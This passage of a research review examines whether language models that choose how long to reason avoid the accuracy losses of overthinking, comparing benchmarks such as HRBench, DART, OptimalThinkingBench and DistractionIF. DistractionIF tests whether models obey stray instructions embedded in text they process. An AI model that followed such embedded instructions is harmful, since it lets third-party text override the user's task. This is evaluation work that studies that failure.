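When2Think didn't always shorten reasoning. On GSM-Plus, where some alterations add irrelevant details to the problems, responses grew from 590 to 1,052 tokens while the share of problems solved rose from 79.4% to 85.7%. These figures cover all the alterations, so they don't show how the model handled the irrelevant details.

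The skipping itself hardly carried over from mathematics to other subjects. On MATH-500, the model thought in about 20% of attempts at the easiest level and more than 70% at the hardest, as intended. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it thought on 64–70% of the mathematics questions but on 97–99% of the rest, including every question in history, law and philosophy. A rule learned from mathematics about when to skip thinking may therefore do little for distractors in other kinds of questions.

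### HRBench: a comparison on equal terms

Published gains are hard to compare because researchers usually test a new method on their own choice of models and problems. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several approaches on six hybrid models and five benchmarks: two in mathematics, two in programming, and the science test GPQA.

They compared three ways to choose a mode. In the first, a prompt tells the model to think briefly or not at all about simple problems and thoroughly about complex ones. In the second, the model first rates the problem's difficulty in a separate short call, and a router sends the problem to the matching mode. The third is meant to switch modes midway. The model answers without thinking while software looks for signs of uncertainty, such as hesitant words or low confidence in the next token. In the version Ning and colleagues built, however, the model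 completes its first answer, and if the check finds uncertainty, the software discards that answer and starts again with thinking.

Qwen3.5-9B scored 40.9% on average when it always thought and 42.4% when it never did. The prompt scored highest, at 47.6%, and used 24% fewer tokens than always thinking. Routing scored 44.1% with 13% fewer tokens. The better version of starting again after signs of doubt scored 45.8% but used 29% more tokens.

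The harm from thinking, which self-selection appeared to fix, was almost all in programming, where thinking lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 21.6% on LiveCodeBench and from 32.8% to 23.5% on Codeforces. Thinking made little difference on GPQA and MATH-500, and it raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 70.0%.

Much of this apparent harm may come from responses that were cut off before the answer, rather than from wrong answers. Ning and colleagues limited each output to 32,768 tokens and don't report how often the model reached the limit. Its responses on the programming tests averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens with thinking on, so a fair number may have been cut off before the program was complete. The researchers also tried a method that limits thinking to 16,384 tokens, which should leave room for the answer. Its responses on these tests were about as long, but it scored 43.7% and 35.2%.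 It averaged 47.6% over all five benchmarks, the same as the self-selection prompt, even though it doesn't choose a mode.

Ning and colleagues describe the prompt as a consistent "win-win" of higher accuracy and fewer tokens. Their own averages for the six models contradict this:

| Model | Always thinking | Never thinking | Self-selection prompt | Change in tokens with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
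| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8% | 18.7% | 13.2% | +10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9% | 42.4% | 47.6% | −24% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4% | 24.5% | 32.9% | −80% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5% | 27.0% | 46.3% | −39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4% | 63.7% | 74.7% | +3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.9% | 72.3% | 80.8% | −17% |

Only Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5 scored higher while using fewer tokens. The prompt also saved tokens on gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, but it did so by making them think too little, and they are the models that thinking helps most. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by more than seven points without writing less, so shorter reasoning can't explain its gain. Other wording in the prompts may also have mattered. For example, the prompt for the Qwen3.5 models described the model as an expert problem solver, and HRBench has no always-thinking run with that wording for comparison.

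The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B in each approach with three training methods, using only mathematics problems. Average accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the untrained versions, while responses always became shorter, by up to 65%. The largest saving came from training the router by reinforcement learning, which cut the average response from 14,300 to 5,000 tokens and moved accuracy from 44.1% to 44.6%. Because the researchers kept the answering model fixed, their training, unlike AdaptThink's, could change only the choice of mode. This result therefore isolates the effect of that choice, which was to save tokens with little change in accuracy.

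Ning and colleagues also rebuilt AdaptThink for this model. Their version scored 45.0%, better than either fixed mode but below the plain thinking budget, and used 21% fewer tokens than always thinking.

### DART: agreement between drafts

A router can also work without training. *DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has the model write two short drafts without thinking. If the drafts give the same answer, DART accepts it. If they differ, the model thinks, with a larger budget when its predictions in the drafts were less certain, and then writes the final answer in a separate call so that long reasoning can't use up the space for the answer.

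That last step matters for a fair comparison. When reasoning and answer shared a limit of 8,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B left 19.5% of its MATH-500 responses unfinished and scored 61.0%. With a limit of 32,000, it left 0.8% unfinished and scored 72.0%. Lee and colleagues therefore gave the always-thinking model a separate answer call too.

In the main tests, on three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.2, DART matched or beat always thinking in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, with 32–73% fewer thinking tokens. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 76.6% without thinking, 85.6% when always thinking and 88.2% with DART. DART used 67% fewer thinking tokens there than always thinking did, and 35% fewer tokens in total, counting drafts and answers. On the harder OlympiadBench, DART scored slightly below always thinking, 69.8% against 71.5%. Neither difference from always thinking is statistically significant,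 so DART's clear benefit on these two tests is that it uses fewer tokens.

DART's reported gains in programming are much larger, but it had access to the tests used for grading. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 72.6% with thinking and 95.1% with DART. DART counted two drafts as agreeing only if both passed the grading tests, so every program it accepted was sure to be graded correct. When Lee and colleagues gave the router only half of each problem's tests, accuracy fell by at most 3.7 points, but even this version needs tests that a user may not have.

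Thinking also lowered HumanEval accuracy for the three larger Qwen3 models, by 1.3 to 7.3 points, even though they gave their answers in a separate call. Overthinking may have caused the drop, but a problem in how the researchers collected or graded the larger models' programs seems at least as likely, because the 1.7B model scored 85.4% with thinking on, well above the 32B model's 72.6%.

If someone with the answer key picked the better mode for each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-8B would score 91.2%, 5.6 points more than when it always thinks. This only roughly estimates how much a perfect choice of mode could add, because the key in effect gives the model two chances at each problem, so some of the gain is luck. DART reached 88.2% without the key, and 36 of its 59 errors came from drafts that agreed on a wrong answer.

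Agreement between drafts helps against a distractor only if the model's quick answer is reliably right. If both drafts counted two fruits, DART would return that answer before the model could start calculating with the percentages, but it would also return a wrong answer if both drafts made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are more likely on multiple-choice questions, where a model that puts 60% of its probability on one wrong option will choose it twice in at least 36% of cases. On GPQA, agreement between drafts was essentially unrelated to whether the model would answer correctly after thinking, and Lee and colleagues exclude such tests from DART's intended use.

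## Tests of whether switching or self-chosen length prevents the harm

The most direct test would be to run Gema and colleagues' tasks on models that decide for themselves how much to think. A limited search found no such test on models trained with methods like AdaptThink or on current Claude, GPT or Qwen models. Other researchers have tested parts of the question by adding distractors to ordinary benchmarks, comparing thinking with not thinking, and cutting reasoning short to see what the model would have answered.

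### Distractors that draw more reasoning

*Lost in the Noise* comes closest to a rerun. The researchers placed irrelevant material before each question in 11 existing datasets, which ranged from science questions to customer-service tasks. Some of the material was random documents or old chats, but text that resembled the question without helping to answer it usually lowered scores the most. With this kind of text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8% to 48.0%, and six other models lost between 30% and 81% of their scores.

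The researchers also ranked five answers by length without distractors. Longer answers were more accurate on a test of multi-step questions about documents and on one of the customer-service tests, but less accurate on a logic test and a test of social bias. With distractors added, accuracy fell as answers got longer on every benchmark, including the two where longer answers had been more accurate.

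The researchers also sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar they were in meaning. The more a distractor resembled the question, the more reasoning the models wrote and the fewer questions they got right. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, so the models weren't simply working through more text. They seem to have treated similar material as relevant and spent tokens on it. The models chose how long to reason, so letting them choose didn't prevent longer reasoning where accuracy was lower. The researchers didn't set the length independently, however, so it's still possible that the models would have done even worse with less reasoning.

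The researchers did use Gema and colleagues' counting questions once, with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model that always thinks. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. The model gave much more attention to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the traces in which Opus 4 kept returning to the percentages. But the researchers didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy still declines as reasoning gets longer.

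### Thinking on or off

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey stray instructions in a text they are given to process. Each item in its benchmark, DistractionIF, sets one task, such as translating an email. The text contains three remarks that look like instructions, such as a leftover note asking for the output in JSON, a data format. A response passes only if it completes the task, ignores all three remarks and keeps the right format. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the researchers checked 200 of its grades for each of several models.

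With thinking off, larger Qwen3 models had lower pass rates, from 66.0% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Turning thinking on lowered the scores of the dense models, which use all their weights for every token and have at most about 32 billion parameters. It raised the scores of all three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

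No fixed switch setting would therefore suit the whole Qwen3 family, even on this one kind of task. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of architecture and size. However, total size alone can't explain the difference, because thinking moved the scores of the smallest mixture-of-experts model and the largest dense model in opposite directions, though both have about 30 billion parameters in total.

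DistractionIF compares two modes, so it can't show what happens as reasoning gets longer. Turning thinking on can have a different effect from making it longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) notes that on questions that depend mainly on knowledge, thinking can still beat not thinking even though extra thinking adds little.

### How often models abandon a correct answer

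Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, set the length of reasoning themselves instead of leaving it to the models. They gave two 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. If a model started to finish early, the software added "Wait" to keep it going. When the budget ran out, the software ended the reasoning and made the model answer.

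On 60 AIME problems, R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% with a 500-token budget to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA, it peaked at 55.6% at 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000. Zhou and colleagues also counted how often the answer changed from one budget to the next, and report that from about 7,000 tokens onward on AIME, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

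That crossover is hard to accept because the counts conflict with the accuracy figures. From 12,000 tokens onwards, R1-32B supposedly lost a right answer 79 times and gained one only 24 times. It had only about 33 right answers to lose, so a net loss of 55 is impossible, and its accuracy fell by just 0.9 points over that range. Even that drop is about half a problem out of 60, which the single deterministic run the researchers describe couldn't produce.

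Zhou and colleagues read 80 randomly chosen cases in which R1-32B went from right to wrong, and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one of these, it correctly counted 220 possibilities, then changed its answer to 198 after reasoning that it might have counted some twice.

Adding "Wait" might have provoked some of this doubt, and a model that chose its own length could have stopped before the doubt began. To check, the researchers looked at 312 traces that ran past 8,000 tokens without being forced. Accuracy also fell with length in these traces, but they came from different problems, and harder problems produce both longer traces and more errors. The check therefore doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty.

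Caldarella and colleagues didn't force models to continue, so the 22-point loss they found for Qwen3 on GPQA comes from reasoning that the model chose to write. On six benchmarks with images, models reached a correct answer and then lost it on about 10% of questions on average. A separate model classified 4,842 of the image cases and attributed few of them to calculation errors. In most cases, the tested model had either misread the picture or drawn a conclusion that didn't follow.

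Two comparisons by Caldarella and colleagues show what shorter reasoning can recover. The first tested the stopping rule described earlier, which slightly lowered accuracy. They also report that the rule raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%, but this rise is doubtful. By their definition, accuracy plus the harmful rate equals the share of questions on which the trace contained a right answer at some point. That share is 76.6% for full traces and 82.7% for shortened ones, yet cutting a trace short can't add right answers to it. Even without the reported rise, the loss of accuracy shows that the rule didn't solve the problem.

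In the second comparison, Caldarella and colleagues tested DualMind-VLM, an image-reading model trained to choose whether to reason, against VL-Rethinker, which was trained to think more. DualMind-VLM's traces were less than half as long, but its accuracy was no higher, at 66.3% against 66.6%. It reached a right answer but ended with a wrong one on 8.6% of questions, against 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. However, it also reached a right answer less often, on 74.9% of questions against 77.7%. The two models differ in other ways too, but this is the closest available test of how a trained switch affects harmful overthinking.

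Zhou and colleagues got a similar result with a more elaborate stopping rule based on hesitant words, changes of answer and falling confidence. It used 60% of the computation and kept 97% of the best accuracy.

### Scoring too much and too little thinking together

A method can look good on easy questions just by making the model think less about everything. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines two tests in one score. The first has 1,460 easy questions, mostly on general subjects (for example, how long is a one-metre rod in centimetres?). The second has 610 hard problems in logic, games, algorithms and mathematics.

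On the easy questions, a wrong answer scores 0. A correct answer scores 1 if the model uses no thinking tokens, and the score falls in proportion to the tokens used, to 0.8 at 200 and 0 at 1,000 or more. The hard problems are scored only on accuracy. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the easy and hard scores, so it is low if either one is low. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of 33 models, with 71.1%.

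The easy half mainly measures wasted thinking tokens. Qwen3-8B answered 95.9% of the easy questions correctly with thinking off and 98.1% with it on, but its score, which penalizes thinking tokens, fell from 95.8% to 16.3% because it used an average of 1,588 of them. The researchers had kept a general question only if another model answered it correctly eight times out of eight, which limited how much harm thinking could do. They found limited evidence that thinking lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 models on these questions.

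Aggarwal and colleagues then tested five training methods for reducing thinking, in six combinations of method and model. All six cut thinking tokens on easy questions by 12% to 91%, but five also lowered accuracy on hard problems. The worst case was L1, which trains a model with a reward that depends on length. Applied to Qwen3-8B, it cut thinking tokens on easy questions by 45% and lowered accuracy on hard ones from 47.7% to 34.6%.

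Unlike the other methods, AdaptThink avoided most of the trade-off between saving tokens and keeping accuracy. Its 7B model used 82% fewer thinking tokens on easy questions, where its accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Its accuracy on hard problems rose slightly, from 23.6% to 25.4%. The model was trained on mathematics problems, and its token saving was only 37% outside mathematics.

A more typical result came from a router that sent each question to one of Qwen3's two modes according to its difficulty. Averaged over several Qwen3 models, it used 43% fewer thinking tokens on easy questions than always thinking, but accuracy on hard problems fell from 45.9% to 41.7%. Even the benchmark's ideal router, which turns thinking off for every easy question and on for every hard one, would lower accuracy on the easy questions from 97.0% to 94.5%. It gets a higher score because the benchmark gives more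 weight to the tokens saved than to the accuracy lost, so a better score doesn't mean that a model has avoided harmful thinking.

Aggarwal and colleagues also found that models respond to superficial signs of difficulty. Models used about 42 more thinking tokens for each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question. They also thought much more about questions with numerical answers than about others, even when the questions asked for a simple fact.

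### Difficulty and benefit

Giving harder questions more thinking often works. On MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues found that the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. But a question's difficulty is not the same as how much it benefits from thinking.

Suppose a model's immediate answer is right with probability *p*. Thinking corrects a wrong answer with probability *g* and spoils a right one with probability *l*. It then changes the model's accuracy by:

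(1 − *p*)·*g* − *p*·*l*

On the fruit-counting questions, Opus 4's immediate answer was almost always right, so *p* was close to 1 and thinking could only do harm. On GPQA, Qwen3 scored 37.0% when made to answer immediately and 55.8% after reasoning, so thinking corrected many more answers than it spoiled. Thinking doesn't help on the hardest problems, those the model can't solve at all, because both *p* and *g* are near zero.

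Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, makes a related distinction between registering that a problem is difficult and deciding how much further work to give it. In the decision theory that Wang draws on, another step of thinking is worth taking only if:

E[V(next state) − V(current state)] > κ

Here V is the expected value of stopping and giving the best answer available, and κ is the penalty for taking the step. Difficulty matters only through its effect on the expected improvement.

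Wang reanalysed published data from people and six open-weight reasoning models on three kinds of task. On visual puzzles, the models tended to write more about the puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were modest, between 0.16 and 0.30 for the five models with enough data. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter. The models seem to have detected difficulty but continued with attempts that were failing.

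The pattern was similar on questions about everyday physical and social situations. On a relational reasoning task, successful model traces were longer when Wang analysed the models separately, but shorter when the analysis included people's attempts at the same items. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so neither result is secure. The data also contain just one attempt per model on each item, and they show only a correlation between failure and trace length.

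This distinction explains why choosing a length by apparent difficulty can fail. A distractor makes a question look harder without making it harder, so a model that judges by appearance thinks more about a question it could have answered at once. A choice made before thinking starts, as with GPT-5's router and AdaptThink, also can't stop a model from abandoning a correct answer later. Turning thinking off altogether would prevent that, but models would do much worse on hard questions. On the hard half of OptimalThinkingBench, Qwen3 models averaged 13.7% without thinking and 45.9% with it.

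These objections apply to particular ways of choosing how much to think, and a better method could avoid them. Developers could train a model on the measured benefit of thinking rather than on the difficulty of the question, as AdaptThink's scoring rule partly does, but the training problems would have to include questions where thinking hurts performance. Anthropic's adaptive mode is also meant to choose based on the benefit of thinking, but the company gives no measurements of how well its models judge that benefit.

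A model could also learn to stop partway through its reasoning. It would need to estimate at each step whether more reasoning is more likely to correct its current answer or introduce an error. The stopping rules tested so far instead rely on rough signs, such as an answer that stays the same, and they end some attempts that would have gone on to correct a wrong answer.

Developers could also make reasoning harder to mislead, which would leave less harm for a switch to prevent. *Lost in the Noise* rewarded models for picking out the useful information in a noisy prompt as well as for answering correctly. With lookalike distractors, this raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 24.6% to 33.4%, compared with 31.5% from rewarding only correct answers. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples with stray instructions, which raised its pass rate from 54.0% to 66.0% on prompts that put the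 task and the text in one message.

There is also some evidence that training can stop accuracy from declining as reasoning gets longer. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained audio model's accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. A version that also penalised overthinking reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. These traces are far shorter than the thousands of tokens in the text experiments, so the result may not carry over.

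Wang proposes an experiment to directly measure the benefit of thinking. Researchers would run the same model on the same question many times, assign each run a random token budget, and record how often the model answers correctly at each budget. If they included questions with distractors and added runs in which the model sets its own length, they could see whether its choices beat the best fixed budget.
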